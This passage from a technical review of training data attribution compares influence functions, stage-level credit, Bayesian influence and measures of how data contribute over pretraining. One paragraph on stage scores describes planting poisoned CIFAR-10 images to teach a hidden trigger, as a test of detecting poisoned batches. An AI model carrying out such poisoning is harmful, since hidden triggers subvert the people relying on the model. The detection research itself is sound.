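Chen and colleagues tested their scores by removing pretraining images one at a time and repeating both stages. With frozen layers, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on handwritten digits. When fine-tuning updated all the layers, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.40. Removing the most harmful 10% of pretraining images raised accuracy from 58.15% to 58.36%. Accuracy was 58.08% after removing a random 10%, a difference small enough to be noise.

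They also found that tripling both the fine-tuning data and the number of steps reduced the average size of the pretraining scores from 0.22 to 0.15. Longer fine-tuning may plausibly weaken pretraining's influence, but these scores are estimates from the formula, which has no term for the number of steps. Confirming the size of the decline would require retraining.

Evidence for large models is less direct. Bao and colleagues checked two pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned language models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size. This supports the assumption that the two models are close, but it doesn't support any particular value of α. They then asked BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, factual questions and ranked sentences by their influence on the answers. The two-stage formula found sentences stating the relevant fact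 more often than an influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone when damping was light, and about equally often when it was heavy.

A sentence can state a fact without having taught it to the model, so this test measures relevance more than causal effect. The same applies to a case study with a larger model, dolly-v2-3b, which wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article says they aren't a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from Japan. The article is on topic, but the method had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar to the question. Bao and colleagues couldn't compare their method with SOURCE because its code wasn't available.

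### Crediting a whole stage

All of these methods still score individual examples. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, instead give each stage one score for each behaviour of the final model. They define it with *potential outcomes*, a framework from causal inference that compares what happened under a treatment with what would have happened without it. Here the treatment is a set of updates S. In the comparison run, the model stands still during the updates in S and carries out all the others as usual. If γ is the log-likelihood that a model gives to the correct answer, the effect of the stage is

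effect(S) = γ(θ_T) − γ(θ_T without S).

Their estimator covers SGD with momentum and weight decay. Momentum adds a velocity v to the state of the run, and each update with batch gradient G does the following:

v ← μv + G + λθ

θ ← θ − ηv,

where μ sets how much of the old velocity remains and λ is the strength of weight decay. Skipping an update changes both the parameters and the velocity. The estimator starts from these two differences, which the training log records exactly, and carries them through each later update by

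δv ← μδv + (H + λI)δθ

δθ ← δθ − ηδv.

At the end, it multiplies δθ by the gradient of γ. A stage's score is the sum over its updates.

Skipping an update also skips the parameter changes from momentum and weight decay, which would still happen if only the data were removed. A stage's score therefore reflects its training settings as well as its data. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through a run, scores for the later updates fell, although the kind of data hadn't changed. So a low score is weak evidence that a stage's data were useless.

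#### Comparison with retraining

Zhang and colleagues trained several models in three stages, skipped each stage in turn, and measured the change for every test example. This table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The baseline sums data value embeddings over all examples in a stage.

| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Data value embedding | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
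| Faces | Stage estimator | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | Data value embedding | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Online comments | Stage estimator | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Data value embedding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | Stage estimator | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The stage estimator did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but these stages were short. In the X-ray experiment, each had 1,000 images and lasted about 40 updates. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of the run. Both quantities are largest for a long pretraining stage.

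The correlations also don't show whether the estimator divides credit correctly between stages. They show that it can identify which test examples a given stage affected most. It could do this perfectly and still estimate every effect of stage 1 at half its true size, which would distort any comparison with stage 2.

In another experiment, they divided a run on online comments into ten stages and looked for those that taught the model to recognise religious identity terms, which can become a misleading cue for toxicity. Eight stages had positive scores and two had negative scores. Skipping the three highest-scoring stages made the model worse at recognising the terms, and skipping the two negative ones made it better. The signs of the scores were right, but because most stages had positive scores, skipping three at random might also have made the model worse.

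Grouping also mixes the effects of different examples. Zhang and colleagues planted poisoned images in CIFAR-10 to teach the model a hidden trigger. The batch scores clearly identified batches made up entirely of poisoned images, but they no longer separated good batches from bad when every batch contained some poison. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring individual examples in such cases.

Stage scores have practical advantages, though. A stage usually has a much larger effect than a single example, so random variation between runs is less likely to hide that effect, and checking three stages takes only three reruns. A developer can also act on the result by repeating a fine-tuning stage or replacing its dataset, whereas few people could act on a score for a single update.

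### What "without this stage" means

Suppose we divide the toy run into two stages of two updates each. If we skip either stage, the model ends at θ = 4 instead of 5, and the target loss is 8 instead of 4.5. Each stage therefore has an effect of 3.5, but skipping both raises the loss by 27.5. The two effects add up to much less than that because either stage alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

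Stage effects can also add up to more than the total effect. In the earlier example where the output is the product of two parameters, skipping either update loses the whole improvement, so each update gets full credit. Stage effects are answers to separate questions, and they don't divide a model's behaviour into shares.

Adding up scores for single updates can also misjudge a stage's effect. In the toy run, the estimated scores were 1.5, 0, −3 and 9, which add up to 1.5 for the first stage and 6 for the second, although the true effect of each is 3.5. As with repeated uses of one example, later updates shrink the effect of earlier ones in the sum, even though the comparison run skips both. The proof of Zhang and colleagues' error bound uses a slightly different estimate, which first adds up the stage's movement and then carries it through only the updates outside the stage. In the toy run,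 this gives 3 for each stage, which is much closer to the true effect.

Real stages also depend on one another in ways that no formula for the updates can represent. Zhang and colleagues' definition keeps all later data and settings fixed. But developers may have chosen the fine-tuning data by looking at the pretrained model's mistakes, or trained on answers generated by an earlier version of the model. Without the earlier stage, those data would have been different. One can still train the altered model on the same data, which isolates the direct effect of the updates, or repeat the later stages as the developers would have carried them out. The second option is closer to what people usually mean by responsibility, but it requires assumptions about what the developers would have done.

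Even the reruns involve choices of this kind. To remove a few mislabelled batches, Zhang and colleagues skipped those updates and let the learning-rate schedule continue. To remove a whole stage, they started the next one from the last checkpoint before the removed stage, with a fresh schedule and no momentum carried over, as a developer would when launching a separate training job.

The question makes least sense for pretraining. Fine-tuning a language model from random parameters for a few hundred updates would produce almost nothing useful, so pretraining would get credit for nearly every ability and blame for nearly every fault. A more informative comparison would replace part of the pretraining data with other text and keep the length of training the same. The result would depend on the replacement text, so anyone reporting a score for the stage would have to specify it.

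## Does an example's influence change as the model develops?

A stage score measures how a block of training affected the finished model. Lee and colleagues instead study how one example's influence on another changes while the model is still learning, an approach they call *stagewise data attribution*. They estimate how sensitive the model is to an example at several checkpoints. The estimate doesn't depend on when training used the example. If training hasn't reached the example yet, the score describes how the model would respond to adding it.

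### Influence as a covariance

Inverting the Hessian works badly at most checkpoints. In the earlier model, the output is u times v and the target is 1. The fit is perfect at u = v = 1, but raising u and lowering v by the same small amount barely changes the output. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse and the influence function is undefined. Large networks have many flat directions, and their intermediate checkpoints also aren't at a minimum.

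The *Bayesian influence function* replaces the inverse Hessian with a sample of nearby models. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted it to single checkpoints of neural networks. Each parameter setting w gets a probability proportional to

exp(−β · total training loss at w − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the checkpoint. The first term favours models that fit the training data, and the second pulls them towards the checkpoint. The constants β and γ set the strength of each. With the sign convention used here, the score is

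score(z) = Cov[L(w, z), L(w, target)],

the covariance between the loss on z and the loss on the target across these models. Giving z slightly more weight in training makes models with a low loss on z more probable. If the same models tend to have a low loss on the target, the average target loss falls, at a rate proportional to the covariance. The calculation needs only the losses of the sampled models, so flat directions don't stop it.

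In the toy run with examples 8, 4, 0 and 8, setting β = 1 and γ = 0 gives models spread around θ = 5 with a variance of ¼. Each 8 then scores 2.28, compared with 2.25 from the ordinary influence function. Kreer and colleagues show that when the checkpoint is a minimum, the leading part of the score is an influence function with damping γ. Damping also handles flat directions, so the covariance adds sensitivity to the shape of the loss beyond its slope and curvature.

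Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the models by starting at the checkpoint and repeatedly taking a small gradient step, adding random noise and moving slightly back towards w*. It has no compute-heavy preparatory phase, and recording the loss on every token gives the scores for all pairs of tokens at once. This suits a study of many checkpoints and a few hundred pieces of text, but is less suitable for scoring a whole training set, because each sampled model has to process every example.

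The accuracy of these scores varies. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that the scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as influence functions computed with EK-FAC. But when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, the scores' correlation with retraining was only 0.11, even after a wide search for good sampler settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient dot products. The methods can also give opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the covariance and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different resolutions, since oranges may help a model recognise fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. If so, a change of sign could come from the sampler's settings as well as from training.

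There is also no proof that the sampler draws models with the right probabilities. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual guarantees rest on assumptions that fail even for networks made of linear layers. They compared five samplers on such networks, where they knew one property of the loss surface exactly. A version with a separate step size for each parameter did best, and Lee and colleagues use that version.

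### Why influence might change suddenly

Lee and colleagues' reason for expecting sudden changes comes from *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models with flat directions. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it as examples arrive. After n examples, the cost of a region of parameter space is roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity. A region has a low λ if many of its settings fit almost equally well. Its probability is proportional to e^(−cost).

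Suppose a simple solution has loss L = 0.52 and complexity λ = 5, and a more accurate one has L = 0.50 and λ = 15. Over n examples, the accurate solution's total loss is 0.02n lower, but its complexity penalty is 10 log n higher. After 1,000 examples these differences are 20 and 69, so the simple solution dominates. After 10,000 they are 200 and 92, so the accurate one does. The accurate solution's probability rises from 5% to 95% between about 4,000 and 4,340 examples, a quick switch that Lee and colleagues call a phase transition.

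Now let p be the probability of the new solution during such a switch. The law of total covariance splits the score into an average within the two solutions and a term for the difference between them:

score = (1 − p)C_old + pC_new + p(1 − p)(a_old − a_new)(b_old − b_new).

C_old and C_new are the covariances among models of each kind, a is the average loss on the example, and b is the average loss on the target. Suppose C_old is 0.2, C_new is −0.1, and the switch lowers both average losses by 1.

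| Probability of the new solution | Within solutions | Between solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 90% | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The example goes from helpful to harmful because the covariance differs between the two solutions. Its score peaks during the switch because the between-solutions term is present only while both solutions are plausible. If the switch raised the target's loss by 1 instead of lowering it, that term would be −0.25 at the halfway point and the score would dip to −0.20. The term is largest for examples and targets whose losses change most in the transition, so Lee and colleagues propose using peaks to find the data that characterise the transition.

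All of this describes a Bayesian learner, whereas SGD produces one model at a time. If the sampler's pull towards that model is strong, the sampled models may never include the other solution, in which case the between-solutions term can't appear in the score. Lee and colleagues say the main gap in their theory is the missing link between Bayesian learning and SGD. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the correspondence a hypothesis, not a theorem.

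Wang and Murfet also tested the theory. They trained small networks to recognise properly nested brackets, using data that a network could fit equally well by just counting brackets. Adding sequences chosen to raise the λ of the nesting solution should push training towards counting, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. A second set of sequences, meant to raise the λ of the counting solution, shifted the networks towards nesting, as predicted. But λ fell for both solutions, and it fell more for nesting, so the theory correctly predicted the direction of both outcomes but was wrong about the reason for the second. Both experiments changed the data from the start of training, so they test the Bayesian analogy but not its predictions about timing.

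### Learning that a dog isn't a sparrow

The clearest evidence for changing influence comes from a network small enough to analyse by hand. It has two linear layers with 50 hidden units and learns to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Like other networks of this kind, it learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training lasts 10,000 epochs, each a single update on all eight.

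While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow" and hurts it on "pine". Once it moves on to separating mammals from birds, training on "dog" starts to hurt it on "sparrow".

The first-order score, the dot product of two gradients, accounts for this reversal. No two objects share any input here, so only the second layer contributes, and the dot product equals

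(h₁ · h₂)(r₁ · r₂),

where h is an object's hidden activations and r is what the network still gets wrong about its features. Suppose the correct output is (2, 1) for "dog" and (2, −1) for "sparrow". The first number stands for being an animal, and the second is positive for mammals and negative for birds. Early on, the errors are close to the full outputs, and their product is 4 − 1 = 3. Once the network has learned the animal part, the errors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a product of −1. The hidden activations still overlap because the network represents both objects mainly as animals, so "dog" now pushes the output for "sparrow" the wrong way. This explanation involves no Bayesian learner and no competing solutions. The change of sign is real, but it is weak evidence for the phase-transition argument in particular.

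Lee and colleagues compared three measurements at successive points in the run: the sampled covariance, a direct calculation of how the network would respond to a change in the weight of "dog", and retraining with "dog" absent throughout. All three rose and fell in similar patterns, and a damped influence function showed the same trend. The plot slightly overstates the sampled covariance's agreement with the other measurements, because it uses the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. Those settings combined a strong pull toward the checkpoint with small steps, which keeps the sampled models close to it. But the direct calculation, which doesn't use a sampler, shows the same reversals.

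The peaks occurred when the network began to represent two groups of objects differently. This is expected for the retraining results because the loss on an object drops in steps as the network learns each distinction. If removing "dog" only delays one of these steps by 100 epochs, the losses of the two runs differ most where the loss falls fastest, and hardly at all before or after the step.

Like SGD-influence, the direct calculation gives a score of zero once the network fits the target perfectly. The estimated influence of "dog" on "cat" therefore shrinks as the network finishes learning "cat", even if it was large earlier.

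### Removing "dog" for 100 epochs

The experiments so far have varied only the time at which influence is measured. Lee and colleagues also varied when "dog" was used in training. They left it out for 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in the loss on another object over those 100 epochs.

Leaving out "dog" did the most harm to "cat" around epoch 3,000 and helped it the most around epoch 6,000. This matched the extremes of the influence curve, where "dog" had its largest positive score near the first point and its largest negative score near the second. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier than the one for "cat", as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

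A score measured at a checkpoint correctly predicted what would happen if training dropped the example around that time. But the experiment changed the time of measurement and the time of use together, so it tested something close to local credit. It doesn't show how any of these gaps affected the network at epoch 10,000.

### Token classes in Pythia

To study language models, Lee and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia-14M and 600 short sequences from the Pile. They sorted tokens into overlapping classes, including left delimiters (such as opening brackets), right delimiters, word endings and induction patterns. An *induction pattern* is a pair of tokens that appeared together earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has occurred once, a model can predict "Potter" the next time it reaches "Harry". *Induction heads* are parts of a transformer that make this kind of prediction by finding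 the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

Each score is an average over all pairs of tokens from two classes, excluding pairs of identical tokens. The influence of induction tokens on one another rose from about step 128 to about step 30,000, then fell. Earlier work found that Pythia models form their induction circuit over the same period. Left and right delimiters had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

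The public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how induction heads form, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on random sequences in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply and then levelled off, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The heads had already begun to form just before the rise.

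These curves are less direct than the ones for "dog". They show correlations instead of covariances, which makes them steadier over time but removes the size of the effect, so a curve can rise while the effect on the loss shrinks. Averaging over classes also hides differences within them. When Lee and colleagues separated delimiters by type, opening and closing curly brackets could help each other later in training, and so could square and angle brackets, but parentheses didn't. The general trends changed little across the four combinations of sampler settings they tried. However, they didn't check the class curves by retraining, and the method had predicted retraining results poorly on a Pythia model of this size.

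### Emphasising induction patterns at different times

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000 and were strongest at about step 9,000.

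| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late or failed to become stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed much as usual, but stayed strong for longer |
| 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

In the run without extra weight, the influence of induction tokens on one another rose slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that. Extra weight thus helped when the measured influence was rising fast and otherwise did harm. Lee and colleagues read this as causal evidence for critical periods.

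The result is suggestive, but it rests on one run for each window. The only comparison run had no extra weight, so we can't tell whether extra weight in the early windows did harm because of the induction patterns or because a sudden change in the loss disrupts a model that has barely started to learn. Giving random tokens extra weight in the same windows would help separate these explanations.

Wang and Murfet's results also make it seem less likely that early emphasis does lasting harm. They gave a similar set of tokens two or four times the usual weight for the whole run, with four models per setting. Induction heads formed sooner and were stronger, even though the extra weight also applied during the early steps. Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Early emphasis may still do harm that later emphasis outweighs, but it doesn't permanently prevent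 induction heads from forming.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report a result that seems at first to contradict the idea of critical periods. They used influence functions to find the text that most encouraged induction heads in Pythia-14M. This text was often highly repetitive, such as XML, and it was spread evenly over the steps they studied rather than concentrated around the time the heads emerged. They then replaced the high-scoring text in steps 1,400–1,500 with high-scoring text from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three replacements worked better than random text. They conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, and that influential text mainly changes how fast this happens.

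The experiment used text at the same point in training but varied where the text came from. It shows that suitable text is available throughout the period, but the same text could still have a different effect if used at step 200. Chen and colleagues also found that models reached similar final scores whether influential text was removed or duplicated. For induction heads, the timing of examples may affect when the ability appears more than whether it appears.

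### Checking the shift with another method

Evidence that influence changes no longer comes only from Bayesian sampling. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and tested it on 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication. They saved four checkpoints, at which the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 100 steps on new data and used MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative through a training run, to score every block of text by its effect on the test loss.

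Retraining without some of the blocks confirmed the scores, with a median correlation of at least 0.99 in three of the four windows and at least 0.86 in the other. The most influential kind of data changed as the skill developed. Worked examples were most over-represented among the top 5% of helpful blocks before the model could solve any problems, and simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 were most over-represented while the skill was emerging. Web text was scarce among the top blocks until the model had nearly mastered the task.

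This is stronger evidence than the Pythia curves because retraining supports the results for every window. But it shows a change in sensitivity rather than sign, since the same kinds of data were also over-represented among the most harmful 5%, and their shares moved in the same way. Each window also used different blocks, so the comparison tracks kinds of data through training rather than individual examples. The over-representation of worked examples and simple facts carried over to runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, but the scores for individual blocks didn't, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

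### Effects that cancel

Lee and colleagues argue that if an example's influence changes sign during training, methods that add up its contributions over a run, such as TracIn, HyDRA and SOURCE, may hide what the example did. Opposite effects can cancel over a whole run, just as they can within a single SOURCE segment. Lee and colleagues accept that the sum may still correctly reflect the example's cumulative impact.

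The objection applies most directly to TracIn, which adds up local effects. In HyDRA and SOURCE, the effects that can cancel are those on the finished model, and a curve that changes sign across checkpoints doesn't show that these effects have opposite signs. "Dog" first helps and then hurts the network's progress on "cat", but a network that ends up fitting "cat" perfectly may retain hardly any effect of the early help or the later harm.

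Adding up an example's influence also needn't lose information about when the example helped, because all these methods compute separate terms for updates, checkpoints or segments before adding them. A researcher can keep those terms separate, as crediting example-step pairs would require.

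## How much does the measured contribution of data differ between early and late training?

In-Run Data Shapley and data value embedding both score each use of an example separately, and researchers have plotted both scores over the pretraining of a language model. A newer measure, from August 2026, scores how far each example moves the model toward its final parameters. All three scores change a great deal during training, but they differ in when data count most. Data value embedding scores are lowest during a long stretch in the middle of training, when the newer measure peaks.

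The three measurements differ in almost every other respect too.

| | In-Run Data Shapley | Data value embedding | Distance to final parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Drop in target loss at the update | Effect of the use on the finished model's loss | Movement toward the final parameters |
| Target | One passage of mathematics | Validation text from the Pile | None |
| Model | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Pythia-410M | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion |
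| Training covered | First 10,000 updates, 0.16 billion tokens | 1% of the Pile, at most about 3 billion tokens | 143,000 updates, 300 billion tokens |
| Learning rate divided out | No | Yes | No |

What counts as "late" in one study can be very early in another. Each update of the full Pythia runs processes about 2.1 million tokens. By token count, the In-Run Data Shapley results cover at most the first 78 of those updates, and the data value embedding run covers at most about the first 1,400. This conversion is rough because the smaller runs make many more updates per token.

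### General web text and mathematics

For the In-Run Data Shapley measurement, Wang and colleagues chose a target passage from an ArXiv paper on matrix computations. They added up the second-order scores by source and plotted each source's share of the total over the course of training, leaving out sources with negative totals.

ArXiv had by far the largest share of the measured contribution, well above its share of the Pile. Pile-CC, a collection of general web pages, had a positive total contribution for the first few updates, then quickly turned negative and approached zero. The shares changed rapidly at first and then settled. Wang and colleagues conclude that general text matters early because the model learns basic language patterns and common knowledge from it, and that it matters less as training moves on to specialised topics.

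This is plausible because it resembles the small network that learned about living things, where "dog" helped with "sparrow" only until the network had learned what the two have in common. But the evidence for it is thin. With 16 documents in a batch, ten updates cover only 160 documents, so a few unusual ones can change a source's total. Wang and colleagues suspect that relevant paragraphs in other sources caused the early swings. The result also comes from a single target passage. In addition, the scores use the SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW, a substitution that Ding and colleagues found unreliable in some tests.

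Wang and colleagues also plotted the average score per document, which shrank toward zero as training went on. They take this as evidence that later data contribute less. However, In-Run Data Shapley scores add up to the drop in the target loss, so the average credit per update is just the rate at which that loss falls. Suppose the loss falls from 11 to 5 over the first 1,000 updates and from 5 to 4 over the next 9,000. The average update then gets 54 times as much credit in the first period as in the second, whatever the data were. The decline in scores adds nothing to what the loss curve already shows. It also makes the Pile-CC result harder to interpret, because a source's average can approach zero when all scores are shrinking, even if the source is no less relevant than before. It is more informative to compare how credit is divided between sources at a given time.

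### A high start, a low middle and a late rise

Wang and colleagues averaged the data value embedding scores over each batch of the Pythia-410M run and divided each average by the learning rate at that update. The results were very high for a brief period at the start, roughly the 2,000 updates of warmup. They then stayed low for a long time before rising gradually for the rest of the run.

Wang and colleagues explain the high start, low middle and late rise in measured contribution by two effects. Gradients are large at the start of training and shrink quickly, so an example used early shifts the parameters more. But later updates reduce that shift, and more of them follow an early use. Suppose an example shifts the parameters by 10 units at the start of the run and by 1 unit at any later step. If 20% of the first shift survives to the end, 2 units remain. If 40% of a shift in the middle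 survives, 0.4 units remain. The last shift stays at 1 unit because no updates follow it.

They also tracked the influence of groups of batches across checkpoints. The earliest group's influence fell sharply after the model trained on it but stayed above that of later groups. Batches from the low period started with less influence, kept losing it, and ended with less than the batches that came after them.

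GPT-2 showed the same three parts when they trained it from scratch, both on 1% of the Pile and for three epochs on Wikipedia text. When they continued training a pretrained GPT-2, the late rise disappeared on the Pile but remained on the Wikipedia text. They suspect overfitting there, since three epochs on a small dataset can easily cause it. So the late rise doesn't happen in every run.

The curve's high start depends heavily on the SGD formula. AdamW's rescaling removes most of the advantage that large gradients have under SGD, and this run also clipped them. In the example above, if the first shift were 1 instead of 10, only 0.2 would remain at the end, less than for the use in the middle. Deng and colleagues also found that early scores have the largest estimation errors. The curve alone is therefore weak evidence that the first updates are especially influential.

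#### Choosing data only at the start and end

A separate experiment provides stronger evidence that the contribution is high early in training. While training Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many candidates as they needed for each batch and kept the half whose gradients aligned most closely with the gradient of a validation batch. Selecting data this way only during the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout training. Selecting only during the first 2,000 updates, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement.

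The second result is striking, and it doesn't depend on the data value embedding scores, because the selection used only gradients at the current step. It is less clear how much the experiment shows about the middle of the run. Wang and colleagues say that selecting at the start and end covered less than half of training and reduced the computation needed for selection more than fivefold. But if 2,000 updates are less than 4% of the run, the run has more than 50,000 updates, and skipping 18,000 of them leaves selection on for at least 64% of it. A fivefold reduction would require a run of at most 22,500 updates. A more direct test of the middle would be to select data only between updates 2,000 and 20,000.

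The model also trained on the whole dataset under every strategy, so selection changed only which text came first. The gain from early selection may therefore come partly from the ordering.

### Dividing by the learning rate

The shape of the data value embedding curve also depends on dividing the scores by the learning rate. The rate is low during warmup and near the end of a run, so dividing by it raises the scores in the same periods where the curve is high.

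A run of 50,000 updates illustrates how much difference this can make. The learning rate warms up over the first 2,000 updates, then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The divided scores below are invented, and they start high and rise late in the run.

| Update | Learning rate, relative to peak | Score after dividing | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 14,000 | 0.85 | 2 | 1.7 |
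| 38,000 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 45,200 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1 |

The use with the lowest score after division has the largest actual effect. Wang and colleagues don't show their curve without the division, so we can't tell whether it would change as much.

Crediting data for the model a run produced requires the undivided score, because a document used at a tiny learning rate had less effect on that model. The divided score is better for comparing how sensitive the final model is to an update of standard strength at different times, and it is fairer if the learning-rate schedule might change.

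Dividing doesn't fully remove the effect of the learning rate schedule, though. The learning rates of later updates affect how much of a shift remains, so a falling rate still contributes to the late rise.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, provide a way to see the influence of the schedule without estimating any influence scores. They point out that the parameters AdamW produces are a weighted average of the updates. With weight decay of strength λ, update i has the weight

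c_i = η_i λ (1 − η_{i+1} λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ).

The first factor is the learning rate when the data is used, so an update made at a rate of zero has no weight. The other factors describe how much weight decay later shrinks the update.

They then took finished models and measured the loss on each training batch, in training order. All the batches were random samples from the same distribution, so systematic differences in loss should come from when each batch was used. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had its lowest loss on batches used before the drop and higher loss on those used after it. When the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, batches used while it was at zero had no visible effect.

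Early batches often had little lasting effect even when their weight was large. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to changes in the loss surface after those updates. Their formula for predicting the curve therefore combines a batch's weight with how far into training it appeared.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The finished model best fits batches from slightly before the end of training. When the learning rate stays constant or falls only to a tenth of its peak, the model fits the very last data much better than the rest.

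These experiments measure how well a model remembers a batch, not how much the batch helped with other text. But they use actual losses, so they avoid the errors of influence formulas. The results make it likely that the undivided effect of late data also declines before the end of a run if the learning rate goes to zero.

### Movement toward the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, don't choose any target text. They score a batch by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters:

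score(batch) = ‖θ_T − θ_t‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_{t+1}‖².

To divide this among the examples, they treat each update as an SGD update. If example k contributes Δ_k to a total movement of Δ, its score is

2Δ_k · (θ_T − θ_t) − Δ_k · Δ.

The score is positive when the example's part of the update points clearly enough toward the final model. Nishida and colleagues call an example with a negative score an *opponent*. The scores for all the batches add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters.

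They applied the measure to 18 configurations of Pythia and PolyPythia, a set of Pythia runs repeated with different random seeds. For Pythia-1.4B, they sampled 1,000 examples from each interval between checkpoints. The average score rose after the early stage, peaked at around update 40,000 and then declined until training ended at update 143,000. Opponents made up 0–1% of examples for most of the period before update 70,000, about 6% at update 90,000 and 8–10% near the end.

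Nishida and colleagues also sorted examples into five groups by how well the finished 12-billion-parameter model predicted them. In the middle of training, the hardest group's share of the rescaled scores rose from about 20% to 25%, while the easiest group's fell from about 20% to 15%.

Some of the late decline in the average comes from the measure itself. If a model moved in a straight line to its final parameters in ten steps of length 1, its squared distance from them would fall from 100 to 81, then to 64 and so on. The scores would be 19, 17, 15 and eventually 1, even though the steps are identical. The rise before update 40,000 is therefore more informative than the fall after it.

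The scores include the learning rate, which was already falling by update 40,000. Dividing it out would raise later scores relative to earlier ones and move the peak later. It wouldn't change the share of opponents, because the learning rate multiplies an example's whole score in Nishida and colleagues' checkpoint formula and can't change its sign. The falling learning rate therefore doesn't explain the growing number of opponents. Nishida and colleagues suggest that late updates are less aligned with the direction to the final model.

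However, an opponent isn't necessarily harmful, because a large change in the parameters can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the model whose output is u times v, for example, moving from u = 2 and v = 0.5 to u = v = 1 reduces the squared distance to the latter point from 1.25 to zero, but the output is 1 at both points. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that distance doesn't directly measure changes in behaviour.

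#### How stable are the scores?

Computing the scores exactly would require the parameters from every update. Nishida and colleagues instead calculate each example's gradient at the last checkpoint before the example is used, and replace the parameter change from a single update with the change over the whole interval between checkpoints. To check this approximation, they repeated three intervals of the smallest model's training and saved every state.

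| Interval in Pythia-70M | Correlation with exact scores |
|---|---|
| Updates 1,000–2,000 | 0.62 |
| Updates 10,000–11,000 | 0.81 |
| Updates 100,000–101,000 | 0.95 |

The approximation improves later in training because the parameters change less between checkpoints. These correlations are evidence that the method ranks examples well within an interval, especially a late one, but a method could do that and still get the average too high or too low. They are therefore weaker evidence for the shape of the curve over the whole run. The "exact" scores also assume SGD, although the models were trained with an Adam-type optimiser.

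Changing the reference checkpoint changes the scores as well. When Nishida and colleagues used the checkpoint at update 140,000 instead of the final one, the average rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997 across five intervals. It fell to 0.57 for update 120,000, −0.17 for update 70,000 and −0.55 for update 30,000. But four of the five intervals come after update 30,000, so when that checkpoint is the reference, data in those intervals scores higher if it moves the model back toward an earlier state. Negative correlations are therefore unsurprising, and the averages don't show how much the choice of checkpoint affects the scores of early data in particular.

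Scores peaked in the middle of training in five of the six main model sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, they were high both early and late. The share of opponents rose toward the end in every model with at least 410 million parameters, but by very different amounts.

### From literature to science and computing

Nishida and colleagues also sorted text into 26 topics and drew 100 examples per topic from each interval, so that common topics wouldn't dominate. They then looked at which topics appeared in the highest- and lowest-scoring 5%. For Pythia-1.4B, science and computing made up much of the lowest group in the first half of training. Later, these topics became less common in the lowest group and more common in the highest, while books and literature became more common in the lowest.

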